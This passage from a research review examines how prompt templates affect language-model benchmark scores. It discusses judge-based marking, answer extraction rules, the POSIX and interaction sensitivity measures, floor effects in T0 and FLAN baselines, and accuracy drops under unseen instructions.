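A judge could produce stable scores by accepting wrong answers, so Hua and colleagues checked it against people. Three students marked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates, 10,800 marks in total. The replies came from Gemma 2 on the multiple-choice benchmarks and from GPT-4.1-mini on the rest. The judge agreed with the students' majority verdict at 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, but the students agreed with one another only slightly better there, at 0.69 on a similar scale.

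The students' marks also reveal how often a change of template made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Hua and colleagues report the agreement between templates as Fleiss's kappa, κ. For *n* templates, this can be converted into the share of variance due to switching, the measure used in *Brittlebench*:

switching share = (1 − κ)(n − 1) / n.

| Benchmark | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates | Switching share |
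|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 86% | 22% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% | 25% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 52% | 30% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% | 25% |
| MATH | 68% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | 88% | 19% |

Across all six benchmarks, 73% of questions got the same mark under every template. Hua and colleagues read this as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. The measure is strict, since one different result out of twelve excludes a question. Even so, the mark changed at least once for more than a quarter of questions, and for almost half of those in GPQA-Diamond.

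Average accuracy can hide such changes because gains and losses cancel. The kappa for GPQA-Diamond implies that marks differ between two randomly chosen templates on up to 16% of questions, or about 32 of the full set of 198. Some of these changes may come from Gemma 2 guessing on questions it could not answer. The study gives good evidence that average accuracy is stable when a judge marks the answers, but much weaker evidence that individual answers are stable.

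### Different outputs or different marks

On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the two methods marked different outputs: likelihood scoring uses the probabilities of the options, while the judge reads a written reply. One of the templates asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", so the model is unlikely to begin its reply with an option label. Gemma 2's drop from 28 points to 0.5 shows that likelihood scoring works badly with some of these templates, but it doesn't measure how many correct written replies a rule would have marked wrong.

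Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the option in the written reply. On MMLU, the two differed 10% of the time for Mistral-7B and 57% of the time for Gemma-7B, even though the prompt asked for a single letter. The researchers then altered each question four times and measured how much the answers varied, using entropy, which is 0 if all the answers match and 1 if they split evenly between two options. When the alterations were typos, Gemma-7B's entropy was 0.60 by first-token probability and 0.40 by written reply, while Mistral-7B's was 0.32 and 0.34. Scoring the written reply therefore reduced the variation for Gemma-7B, whose two outputs often differed, but not for Mistral-7B. Both models' written answers still varied, so the marking did not cause all of the variation.

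These were changes to the questions, but *My Answer is C* (2024) likewise found that first-token scores were more sensitive to the prompt's format than written replies were. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, found that the two methods led to different conclusions about sensitivity even when 99.8% of replies were valid labels, so the difference doesn't depend on malformed replies.

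Guo and colleagues improved likelihood scoring by supplying the opening words of the reply, so that one of the permitted numbers would naturally come next. In their forecasting task, this raised the average probability of ranking a successful reader above an unsuccessful one from 0.49, about chance, to 0.62, with the same options and scoring formula.

### Changing only the marking rule

A cleaner test keeps the same replies and changes only the scoring rule. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) did this in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* after finding a fault in their own evaluation. Five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters averaged between 71% and 90% on ARC-Challenge with four ordinary templates. With a fifth template, which asked for reasoning before the answer, they scored between 10% and 20%. The original rule accepted a reply only if the reply or its last line began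 with the correct letter. Rescoring the same replies with a rule that searched backwards for a standalone letter recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Karmakar and Chatterjee also found that all five models lost accuracy on a news classification task and a film review task when the instruction came before the text instead of next to the final question. The losses ranged from 6 to 47 points, but there was no consistent effect on two reasoning benchmarks. Llama-3.2-3B fell to 28% on the news task, close to the 25% expected from guessing among its four categories. The cause is harder to identify here, because the model may have lost track of the task or the marking rule may not have recognised the form of many of its replies. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a model may treat a short text separated from its instruction as something to continue instead of classify, but they did not test this.

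*The Calibration Floor* (2026) studies models that answer a question and then revise their answer. It divides the change in score into a format part, due to replies that the marker could not read, and a content part, due to changes in the answer itself. In twelve settings where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, the format part was usually larger, by a median of 5.5 points. Asking a model to reconsider could therefore appear to improve its reasoning when it only made the answer easier to extract. The paper notes that a change of prompt can affect reasoning as well as format, so the comparison does not prove the cause.

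Sometimes the effects of the prompt and the marking can't be separated after the experiment. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) compares a strict prompt, which requires replies to begin with "Answer:", with a permissive one that sets no format. The marker used one method to extract answers from replies with that opening and a less reliable backup for ordinary prose. Any difference in accuracy could come from the prompt or the extraction method, so the study gives no estimate of the prompt's effect.

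### Changes before any marking

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for template effects inside the model, before anyone marks an answer. They compared two prompts with the same meaning, using the vectors *h*₀ and *h*₁ that represent them at a given layer. For a correct answer *y*, a linear approximation gives

|log P(*y* | *h*₁) − log P(*y* | *h*₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log P(*y* | *h*₀)‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖.

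The first factor on the right measures how strongly the answer's log-probability responds to small changes in the vector, and the second is the distance between the two prompts' vectors. In Llama-3.2-3B, this distance grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones, so the limit became looser. A loose limit allows a large change in probability, but the actual change may still be small. Liu and Chu got more direct evidence by forcing the two vectors to be equal at a chosen layer, which made the model less sensitive to the prompt.

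They also examined logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. In nine of eleven small models, the template explained more of the variation in the correct answer's logit than the question did. A template can change logits without changing the chosen option. If it leads a model to begin its answer with "The", the logits of all four option letters might fall by the same amount, and the same letter would still rank highest. These results show that templates affect a model's output probabilities, and are compatible with Hua and colleagues' claim that the answers mostly stay the same.

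### Replies in the wrong format

Whether rejecting a reply is a marking error depends partly on the template's instructions. Some of Hua and colleagues' templates end with "Response:" and set no format, so if a model writes "I would choose B" and the scoring rule accepts only "B", the rule is at fault. Other templates specify the exact words of the reply. A person would still understand an answer worded differently, but a program built to read that format might fail to read it. A judge that looks only at the final answer gives full marks in both cases, so its accuracy figure can overstate how well a model would work inside such a program.

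Some replies also have format failures that no marker should accept. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) used a template that told models to write their answer as \boxed{ANSWER}. Some replies copied this placeholder and so contained no answer. Others began with an explanation and reached the 50-token limit before the box, which depends on the evaluator's limit as well as the model.

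A required format can also lower accuracy substantially. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) asked models to solve hard mathematics problems and reply in JSON, a structured data format. For comparison, it used equally detailed instructions that allowed ordinary prose.

| Model | Detailed prose | JSON | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.0 | 88.7 | −0.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.7 | 52.5 | −28.2 |
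| GPT-4o-mini | 53.7 | 34.3 | −19.3 |

Accuracy alone does not show whether a model did worse mathematics or produced faulty JSON, though both affect a program that needs the answer in JSON. An evaluator can distinguish the two by reporting the share of correct answers separately from the share of replies in the requested format.

### The judge's own sensitivity

An LLM judge also has a prompt, so it could add variation. When Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge marking with GPT-4o-mini as judge, each model's mean accuracy changed by at most 1 point. The standard deviations were also similar, except for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when it judged its own replies and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. That 1.5-point difference is small compared with the 28 points for Gemma 2 with likelihood scoring, but large relative to the variation that remains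 when an LLM judge marks the answers.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, took up Hua and colleagues' proposal by asking how much a judge's verdict depends on the wording of its instructions. They tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge saw every item twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded version. The effect of rewording is then

ΔJSS = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between repeats of the same wording.

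If a judge agreed with itself on 97% of repeats and on 93% of reworded pairs, ΔJSS would be −4 points, meaning that rewording lowered agreement by 4 points. Subtracting agreement on repeats removes ordinary randomness, but it can make an erratic judge look insensitive to wording, because its agreement is already low and can't fall much further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from judges whose repeat agreement on a task was below 90%.

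Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The loss was largest, about three times the next largest, when judges rated the coherence of a summary from one to five. The other tasks were to check a fact, pick the more relevant passage and pick the better response. Hua and colleagues supplied a correct answer to compare with, but none of these four tasks did. Chandak and colleagues found that a reference answer makes judges much more accurate, so rewording may reduce agreement less when judges have one, but *JudgeSense* did not test this.

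Smaller tests also found that rewording a judge's prompt can change its judgments. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent prompts on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 7 of 10. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of how AI agents use software tools, found that minor wording changes could shift a judge's agreement score by 1 to 5 points, depending on the judge and the model it was marking.

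Judges can also be too lenient. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) re-marked answers that had failed an exact match with the reference. The judge accepted more than half of these for every type of answer except dates, which supports the view that strict matching misses many correct answers. But when the answer was a person's job, the judge was less strict than human markers, often when the reply listed more or fewer jobs than the reference.

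For some tasks, evaluators can score answers without text matching or judges. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) cites Hua and colleagues' warning about rigid marking. It has models write programs and runs them on a fixed set of numerical inputs.

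## Instruction-tuned models compared with untuned baselines

Hua and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results can't show whether tuning makes a model less sensitive to templates. Testing that requires comparing a tuned model with its untuned baseline. Researchers who have done so reached different conclusions, partly because they measured different things and partly because some baselines did too poorly on the task to show how sensitive they were.

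### T0 and the number of training templates

Sanh, Webson and colleagues wanted to train a model that could handle different wordings, so they needed many templates. They put out an open call, and 36 contributors from 24 institutions wrote the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), which has 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. Each template had to be grammatical and make sense to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task, but contributors could otherwise be as inventive as they liked. In one template for spotting duplicate questions, the writer poses as an administrator of the website Quora and asks whether to merge two posts. Other templates reverse the task, for example by giving an answer and asking for a plausible question. The researchers trained on these reversed templates but did not test on them.

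Their model, T0, has 11 billion parameters. It started from T5+LM, a pretrained model that had learned to fill gaps in web text and then to predict the next token. Instruction tuning used 39 datasets from eight types of task. The tests used 11 datasets from four held-out tasks:

- natural language inference (RTE, CB and three rounds of ANLI)
- working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC and Winogrande)
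- choosing the best continuation of a text (COPA, HellaSwag and StoryCloze)
- deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (WiC)

T5+LM was the untuned baseline and was tested with the same questions, templates and likelihood scoring as T0. The medians and interquartile ranges cover all the test templates, not just those that worked well.

They also trained two more versions of T0 on the same datasets for the same number of steps. One used a single randomly chosen template per dataset, and the other used every template that stated the original task, an average of 5.7 per dataset. T0 itself also used the reversed templates, which raised its average to 8.03. The table gives median accuracies.

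| Dataset | Guessing | No templates (T5+LM) | 1 template | 5.7 templates | 8.03 templates (T0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.0 | 51.8 | 79.2 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| CB | 33.3 | 33.9 | 50.9 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| ANLI round 1 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 44.7 |
| ANLI round 2 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 38.2 | 38.6 | 39.4 |
| ANLI round 3 | 33.3 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| WSC | 50.0 | 57.7 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 64.4 |
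| Winogrande | 50.0 | 50.7 | 57.2 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| COPA | 50.0 | 55.0 | 87.5 | 91.7 | 90.8 |
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 27.7 | 33.3 | 35.2 | 33.7 |
| StoryCloze | 50.0 | 48.9 | 93.0 | 95.9 | 94.7 |
| WiC | 50.0 | 50.2 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 57.2 |

Tuning with one template per dataset raised the median on ten of the 11 datasets but did not consistently narrow the interquartile range. Going from one template to an average of 5.7 raised the median on eight datasets and narrowed the range on seven. Adding the reversed templates raised the median on eight datasets according to the paper's results table (nine according to its text) and narrowed the range on eight. Sanh and colleagues conclude that training on more templates makes a model more robust to prompt wording.

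The evidence for narrower ranges is fairly weak. If each range were equally likely to narrow or widen, at least seven of the 11 would narrow 27% of the time, and at least eight would do so 11% of the time. The three rounds of ANLI also resemble one another, so there are effectively fewer than 11 independent results. The increase from 5.7 to 8.03 templates also changed the kind of template.

Adding datasets had a less consistent effect. T0+ and T0++ were trained on 49 and 55 datasets, compared with 39 for T0. Some of the added datasets had been test sets, so all three models could be compared only on the five inference datasets. According to the paper's text, all five medians rose between 39 and 49 datasets, but the results table shows three of them falling, including a drop from 81.2% to 65.0% on RTE. All five rose between 49 and 55 datasets. The interquartile range narrowed on only one inference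 dataset with the first increase and two with the second.

Sanh and colleagues give a reason why the range can widen as a model improves. On ANLI, some templates produced low scores with every model, so gains under the other templates widened the range. The wider range then suggests a loss of robustness, even though the model has become better under most templates and worse under none.

The interquartile range can also miss large effects. T0's mean on CB was 70.1%, more than 8 points below its median, so T0 must have scored far lower with some templates than with the rest. On HellaSwag, removing the instructions and leaving only the text to be continued raised T0's median from 33.7% to 57.9%. Instructions may add little there because models already continue text in pretraining. But the same change made no substantial difference on Winogrande.

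### The floor effect

Sanh and colleagues also compared T0 with GPT-3, an untuned model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3's developers had published a score for only one template per dataset, so the researchers ran GPT-3 on the ten RTE templates they had used for T0. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the template that matched its developers' own, below the published 63.5%. Across the other nine, its median score was 52.96%, with an interquartile range of just 1.28 points.

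A model can have a range as narrow as GPT-3's without being robust. RTE has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A model that answered "yes" to nearly every question would get almost the same score under every template, because its score would depend only on how many of the correct answers were "yes". Sanh and colleagues took the result as a sign that T0 could be the more robust model, since its median on RTE was 81.2%.

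This is a floor effect: the scores vary little because they are all close to what guessing would give. A simple model shows how it works. Suppose that template *t* gets the model to attempt the task on a share *e*(*t*) of the questions, that it answers those with accuracy *a*, and that it guesses on the rest with accuracy *c*. Then

A(*t*) = *c* + *e*(*t*) × (*a* − *c*),

and the spread is

(*a* − *c*) × (highest *e* − lowest *e*).

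Suppose that, depending on the template, a model attempts between half and all of the questions and guesses on the rest, and that guessing scores 50%. If the model is 90% accurate on the questions it attempts, its scores range from 70% to 90%. If it is only 54% accurate, they range from 52% to 54%. The templates affect both models' behaviour equally, but the spread is 20 points for one and 2 for the other. Scores near 100% can also make a model look less sensitive to templates than it is, so a narrow range for T0 on StoryCloze would also be weak evidence of robustness.

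T0's own baseline has this problem, since T5+LM's median was within 3 points of guessing on nine of the 11 datasets. A model that improves from near chance has more room for its scores to vary, so its range may widen even if it has become less sensitive to wording. Training on one template did not consistently narrow the range, but that is poor evidence that tuning failed to reduce sensitivity. Comparing one training template with 5.7 or 8.03 is more informative, because all three tuned models scored clearly above chance on most datasets.

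A fair comparison needs the same questions, templates and scoring method for both models, and a baseline that scores well above chance under at least some of the templates. It should report accuracy alongside the variation across templates, and use enough questions to separate the effect of templates from noise. Adding the same worked examples to both models' prompts can raise a weak baseline above chance. A weak baseline can still look stable when variation is measured by how often individual answers change, since a model that always replies "A" never changes its answer. The 61% agreement between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version was about which formats scored higher, so it does not show which model varied more.

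### FLAN and its missing baseline

Wei and colleagues compared their tuned model, FLAN, with its untuned baseline, LaMDA-PT. They put each training example into a template chosen at random from its dataset's ten. As in P3, a few templates reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of its sentiment. For classification tasks, the prompt ended with a list of the permitted answers. Without this list, a model might split its probability among several ways of saying "yes", which could make "no" score highest under likelihood scoring.

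FLAN's results on held-out tasks include the mean and standard deviation over up to ten templates. The deviations without worked examples varied greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CB | 64.1 | 14.7 |
| RTE | 78.3 | 7.9 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 80.2 | 3.1 |
| ANLI round 1 | 47.7 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 56.4 | 0.5 |

CB has only 56 questions, so one answer is worth 1.8 points. Even if scores under different templates were independent, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 6.4 points, so most of the variation on CB probably comes from the templates. ANLI round 1 has 1,000 questions, and the same calculation gives 1.6 points, slightly more than the observed 1.4, so FLAN's scores there show no sign of a template effect beyond noise. Worked examples raised the mean on CB to 82.6% and cut the standard deviation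 to 4.4 points. They also lowered the average standard deviation in every group of tasks.

These figures don't show whether tuning made the model less sensitive to the choice of template. Wei and colleagues considered natural instructions unsuitable for LaMDA-PT, so they ran it on the prompts that GPT-3's developers had written for GPT-3. The gain in accuracy from LaMDA-PT to FLAN therefore combines the effects of tuning and of different prompts. They also report only one score per dataset for the baseline, without a deviation, so there is no matched spread to compare with FLAN's.

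Wei and colleagues also varied the number of training templates, but got a different result from Sanh and colleagues. They tuned models with 1, 4 or 10 templates per dataset and measured average performance on three groups of held-out tasks. The extra templates had a very small effect when training used one dataset per type of task, and none when it used four. This surprised them, because they had written ten templates to keep the model from overfitting to any one template. They suggest that a model with 137 billion parameters may not easily overfit to a single template.

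Including instructions in the training prompts still helped a great deal. A model tuned with only the name of the task and dataset in front of each input averaged 46.6 on four groups of held-out tasks when tested with FLAN's instructions, and 47.0 when tested with names, compared with 55.2 for FLAN. Using several versions of each instruction added almost nothing to average performance, though this experiment did not test whether it reduced the variation between templates.

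Sanh and colleagues suspect that their results differ from FLAN's because P3's templates vary more in length and style. But the two models also differ in size, architecture and pretraining, and neither team tested its templates on the other's model.

### POSIX: changes in the probability of a reply

Later comparisons used measures that do not depend on accuracy. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) argue in *POSIX* that accuracy misses part of a model's sensitivity, because a model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a prompt scores zero, just like one that gives a different wrong answer each time. Their index measures how much the probability of a reply changes when the prompt changes.

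Take *N* prompts with the same meaning, x₁ to x_N, and let yⱼ be the model's reply to xⱼ, with a length of Lⱼ tokens. The sensitivity for this set of prompts is

ψ = [1 / (N(N − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | xⱼ)|.

The model writes a reply to each prompt. The evaluator then computes how probable that reply is after each of the other prompts, takes the difference in log-probability, and divides by the reply's length. POSIX is the average of ψ over all the sets in a dataset. If every reply were equally probable after every version of its prompt, the index would be 0. With natural logarithms, a value of 1.1 means that the probability per token typically changes by a factor of about 3.

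The researchers compared four pretrained models with their chat or instruct versions. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 5,000 open-ended requests from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses. Each prompt had 20 versions with new templates, 20 with spelling errors and 20 in which GPT-3.5 had paraphrased the question. The table gives the index for each untuned model and then for its tuned version.

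| Model | MMLU, new templates | MMLU, paraphrases | Alpaca, new templates | Alpaca, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.12 → 0.81 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.25 → 0.66 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.11 → 1.05 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.25 → 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.22 → 1.46 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.22 → 0.12 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.67 → 1.50 | 0.19 → 0.83 | 0.37 → 0.19 | 0.28 → 0.63 |

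With new templates, the tuned model was less sensitive in six of the eight comparisons, equally sensitive in one, and more sensitive only for Mistral on MMLU. With paraphrased questions, it was more sensitive in seven of the eight. Spelling errors also tended to affect tuned models more. The paper's general conclusion that instruction tuning does not necessarily reduce sensitivity is correct for all these changes together, but tuning fairly consistently reduced sensitivity to new templates.

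Chat and instruct models usually go through training on human preferences as well as instruction tuning, so the differences may come from either. To separate the two, Chatterjee and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the FLAN data alone. On MMLU with new templates, the index fell from 1.12 to 0.23 for Llama and from 1.22 to 0.67 for Mistral. Instruction tuning can therefore make Mistral much less sensitive to templates, even though its official instruct version is more sensitive than the base. They note that FLAN resembles the test because it contains many multiple-choice questions in many templates. The benefit did not extend to paraphrased MMLU questions, where the index stayed at 0.16 for Llama and rose from 0.11 to 0.19 for Mistral.

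A worked example in the prompt could affect template sensitivity more than instruction tuning. With one example, untuned Mistral's sensitivity index for new templates on MMLU fell from 1.22 to 0.20, while the instruct version's fell only from 1.46 to 1.39. Untuned Llama-2-7B's index fell from 1.12 to 0.51, and its chat version's from 0.81 to 0.36. With the example, the tuned Llama was still less sensitive than the untuned one, but the tuned Mistral's index was about seven times that of the untuned model.

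A weak model can still score well on POSIX because the index never uses the correct answer. A model that replied "A" with the same probability to every prompt would get a perfect 0. POSIX can also count harmless changes as sensitivity, because two replies may mean the same thing in different words and each may be improbable after the other's prompt. The index therefore measures how stable a model's output probabilities are, and it can't be converted into points of accuracy.

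### The training objective

In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) did their own tuning of five base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which removes the uncertainty about what else a developer did to a chat model. They used three training sets, the largest with 150,000 examples.

Instruction tuning adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the training text. The usual loss counts only the tokens of the desired response and ignores those of the prompt. The researchers gave each part its own weight:

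loss = −(1/n) × (λ_p × log-probability of the prompts + λ_r × log-probability of the responses),

where *n* is the number of tokens whose weight is not zero. The usual method is λ_p = 0 and λ_r = 1. They tried weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, for a total of 525 tuned models, and computed POSIX on variants of 5,000 Alpaca prompts.

The usual loss gave the lowest sensitivity in only one of the 15 combinations of model and training set. Models tuned with it were often more sensitive than their untuned baselines, and Llama-3-8B was more sensitive with all three training sets. Lower weights on the responses consistently reduced sensitivity, but low weights could also hurt benchmark performance, so Chatterjee and colleagues recommend a moderate response weight.

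The 2024 study used different tests, so its finding that tuned models are less sensitive to templates may not contradict this result. The 2025 prompts mixed new formats with spelling errors and paraphrases, and all were open-ended requests. In the 2024 results for Alpaca, tuned models were much more sensitive to paraphrases but no more sensitive to new templates. The 2025 results could follow the same pattern, but the paper does not give separate figures for each kind of change. The 2025 results are therefore good evidence that the choice of loss affects sensitivity, but weak evidence about templates in particular.

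### Interactions between words

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* measures changes in how the words of a question combine to influence the answer. It starts from the log-odds of the correct answer, *v* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the model's probability for that answer. It then replaces words in the question and options with a mask token and records how *v* changes. For two words *a* and *b*, with the other words masked, the interaction is

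I(*a*, *b*) = *v*(both) − *v*(only *a*) − *v*(only *b*) + *v*(neither).

This is the words' joint effect beyond their separate effects. For example, in "He is a green hand", "green" and "hand" together mean "beginner", which neither word means alone. The general formula calculates this effect for larger groups of words. For *n* words there are 2ⁿ masked versions, so ten words require 1,024. The method also measures a second kind of interaction, which takes effect when at least one word of a group is present.

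The paper rescales the effects so that the strongest has size 1, keeps those above 0.1 under either template, and compares each effect *I* with its value *I′* under the other template:

change = |*I* − *I′*| / ((|*I*| + |*I′*|) / 2).

The change is 0 if the effect stays the same, 0.67 if it doubles, and 2 if it reverses direction. A model's interaction-based prompt sensitivity is the average change over interactions, questions and pairs of templates.

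The main experiment tested 50 open models on ARC and MMLU with five templates that differed only in capital letters, separators and option markers, such as "Answer:" and "ANSWER::". Sensitivity scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for the untuned Mistral-7B. Across Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and InternLM models, almost all the instruct and chat versions were less sensitive to the template than their untuned baselines. Larger models were also less sensitive, and adding a single worked example to the prompt usually reduced sensitivity substantially.

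Even the lowest sensitivity score means that the typical interaction changed a great deal between templates, yet the answers often stayed the same. About half of the strong interactions reversed direction when two templates led to different answers. When the answer did not change, most strong interactions still reversed or changed in size by more than a factor of two. These internal changes affect a benchmark score only if they change the answer. The paper found that models with lower sensitivity scores gave the same answer under different templates more often, which supports using the measure to compare models.

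Tuned models also usually had a lower POSIX than their baselines when the layout changed slightly, so the two measures give mostly consistent results for templates. Their results differ for paraphrases. When the interaction study tested paraphrased and reordered instructions on Dolly, which contains open-ended requests and other tasks, tuned models were again less sensitive than their baselines. When sensitivity was measured with POSIX, paraphrasing affected tuned models more than their baselines.

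Confidence could explain part of this disagreement. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers, and its log-odds for B are 1 under one template and −1 under another. Its answer switches from B to A, and its POSIX score is 1. If tuning doubled the log-odds to 2 and −2, the model would make the same switch with more confidence, and its POSIX score would rise to 2. The interaction measure would not change, because doubling all the log-odds doubles every interaction and the rescaling cancels this. A tuned model could therefore get a higher POSIX score without changing its answers more often.

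Neither study tested this explanation, and the evidence on confidence is mixed. Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) found that tuning with the usual loss barely changed the average probability of the training responses for Llama and Gemma models, but changed it more for Mistral. They measured the probability of responses written in advance, whereas POSIX uses the model's own replies.

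## Tests on templates the model was not trained on

An instruction-tuned model could score consistently across templates and still depend on the wording it was trained on, if the test templates all resemble that wording. Checking this requires testing the same model on the same questions with both seen and unseen templates. Sanh and colleagues could not do this with T0 because they tested it on held-out tasks, where every template was new. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) compared seen and unseen templates on five models whose training templates are public, in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*.

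### How the two sets of instructions differed

Sun and colleagues asked 36 graduate students in natural language processing, all with some experience of instruction-tuned models, to write new instructions. The students wrote 319, and the main comparison used 20 for MMLU and ten for each of 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite. Eight of these tasks are multiple-choice question answering, four are binary classification and two are classification into several categories.

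The seen instructions came from three training collections: Flan 2022, a larger successor to the data behind FLAN; Alpaca, which has about 52,000 instructions; and P3. These collections had no instructions for the test tasks, so the researchers picked general ones that would fit any task of the same type, such as "Pick one category for the following text." They found 103 in Flan, 51 in Alpaca and 28 in P3. Each model received seen instructions from its own training collection, and all five models received the same new instructions. The researchers used likelihood scoring to choose the models' answers.

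### How far accuracy fell

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from seen to new instructions. The overall figure is the plain average of the four groups of tasks.

| Model | MMLU | Question answering | Binary classification | Several categories | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | −0.6 | −3.0 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −3.1 (57.3 to 54.2) |
| Alpaca-7B | −2.2 | −3.3 | −1.4 | −15.7 | −5.6 (44.1 to 38.5) |
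| T0++ (11B) | +0.2 | +0.7 | −11.4 | −0.6 | −2.8 (52.6 to 49.8) |
| Flan-T5-11B | −0.5 | −3.4 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −2.2 (61.4 to 59.2) |
| Alpaca-13B | −0.9 | −2.2 | −3.8 | −14.0 | −5.2 (49.1 to 43.9) |

In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, all five models did worse overall with the new instructions. The results table shows an average drop of 3.8 points, and a drop of 2.2 for Flan-T5-11B, the largest Flan-T5. The paper's text gives larger drops of over five points on average and 6.9 for Flan-T5-11B. The table is more credible because it is consistent with the paper's separate results for each dataset. In the table, only the two Alpaca models lost more than five points, and leaving out MMLU raises the average drop only to 4.8 and Flan-T5-11B's to 2.7. The version submitted to the ICLR 2024 conference repeats the larger figures beside the same table, and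 the published ICLR abstract gives no number.

Those separate results also show that a few datasets account for much of the drop. On VitaminC, which asks whether a passage supports a claim, Alpaca-7B fell from 51.4% to 18.1%. VitaminC makes up an eighth of the overall score, so it accounts for 4.2 of the 5.6 points Alpaca-7B lost overall, and for 3.9 of the 5.2 points Alpaca-13B lost. For T0++, 2.4 of the 2.8 points come from Winowhy, which tests whether a reason given for a pronoun's meaning is sound. T0++ scored 99.6% there with seen instructions and 60.9% with new ones, while no other model in the table scored above 77% with either set. The conference submission adds a statistical test across datasets, which finds a significant drop for every model except T0++.

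Scores also varied more under new instructions. The standard deviation across instructions, averaged over the four groups, at least doubled for every model except T0++. On a task about describing computer code, Flan-T5-11B averaged 83.6% with a standard deviation of 1.7 points under seen instructions, and 72.9% with a standard deviation of 22.2 points under new ones. Nine instructions scoring 80% and one scoring 10% would give almost the same average and standard deviation as the new instructions did. A large drop in the average can therefore come from one instruction on which the model does very badly, even if it still does well on the rest.

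The conference submission also tests summarization and translation. Flan-T5-3B's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles lost 9.1 points on ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences shared with a reference summary. Their BERTScore, which compares meaning using a language model, stayed at 95.3. BERTScore may be too coarse to detect a real decline, since all the models scored between 92 and 97 on it, but the new instructions could also have changed the summaries' wording without making them worse. Two of the summarization datasets were part of instruction tuning, so only the instruction was new to the models. On these datasets, Flan-T5-11B lost 1.6 and 0.3 points of ROUGE-2, and T0 lost 0.1 on each.

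### Model size, pretraining and worked examples

Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters and concluded that the gap does not shrink as models get larger. The following changes are averages of their dataset results, calculated the same way as before.

| Flan-T5 model | MMLU | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 80 million parameters | +0.2 | +1.2 |
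| 250 million | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 780 million | −0.4 | −6.2 |
| 3 billion | −0.6 | −3.1 |
| 11 billion | −0.5 | −2.2 |

The smallest model scored only 29% on MMLU, which is close to chance, so it had little accuracy to lose. The large drop at 780 million parameters comes mostly from VitaminC, where accuracy fell from 72.6% to 36.4%. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 78.6% on the same dataset with both sets of instructions. Because the results depend so heavily on one dataset, the experiment gives no clear evidence that the gap grows or shrinks with model size. It also provides no evidence about models above 11 billion parameters.

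Better pretraining did not consistently narrow the gap between seen and new instructions either. The researchers tuned Llama and Llama 2 on Alpaca with the same settings. Llama 2, which had about 40% more pretraining data, was more accurate. Its gap was smaller than Llama's on MMLU, binary classification and summarization, but larger on question answering, translation and classification into several categories.

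Worked examples had mixed effects. A single example removed the 780-million-parameter model's loss on VitaminC, with scores of 73.3% under seen instructions and 73.2% under new ones. On MMLU, it cut Alpaca-7B's gap from 2.2 points to 1.1. Sun and colleagues conclude that an example slightly reduces sensitivity to new instructions, but their dataset results do not show this for the largest Flan-T5. On the datasets used in both tests, that model's average drop was 2.1 points without an example and 2.4 with one. When the researchers repeated a three-example test of Alpaca-7B with randomly chosen examples, its scores varied more, with the standard deviation rising from 3.9 points to 5.8.

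### Similarity to the seen instructions

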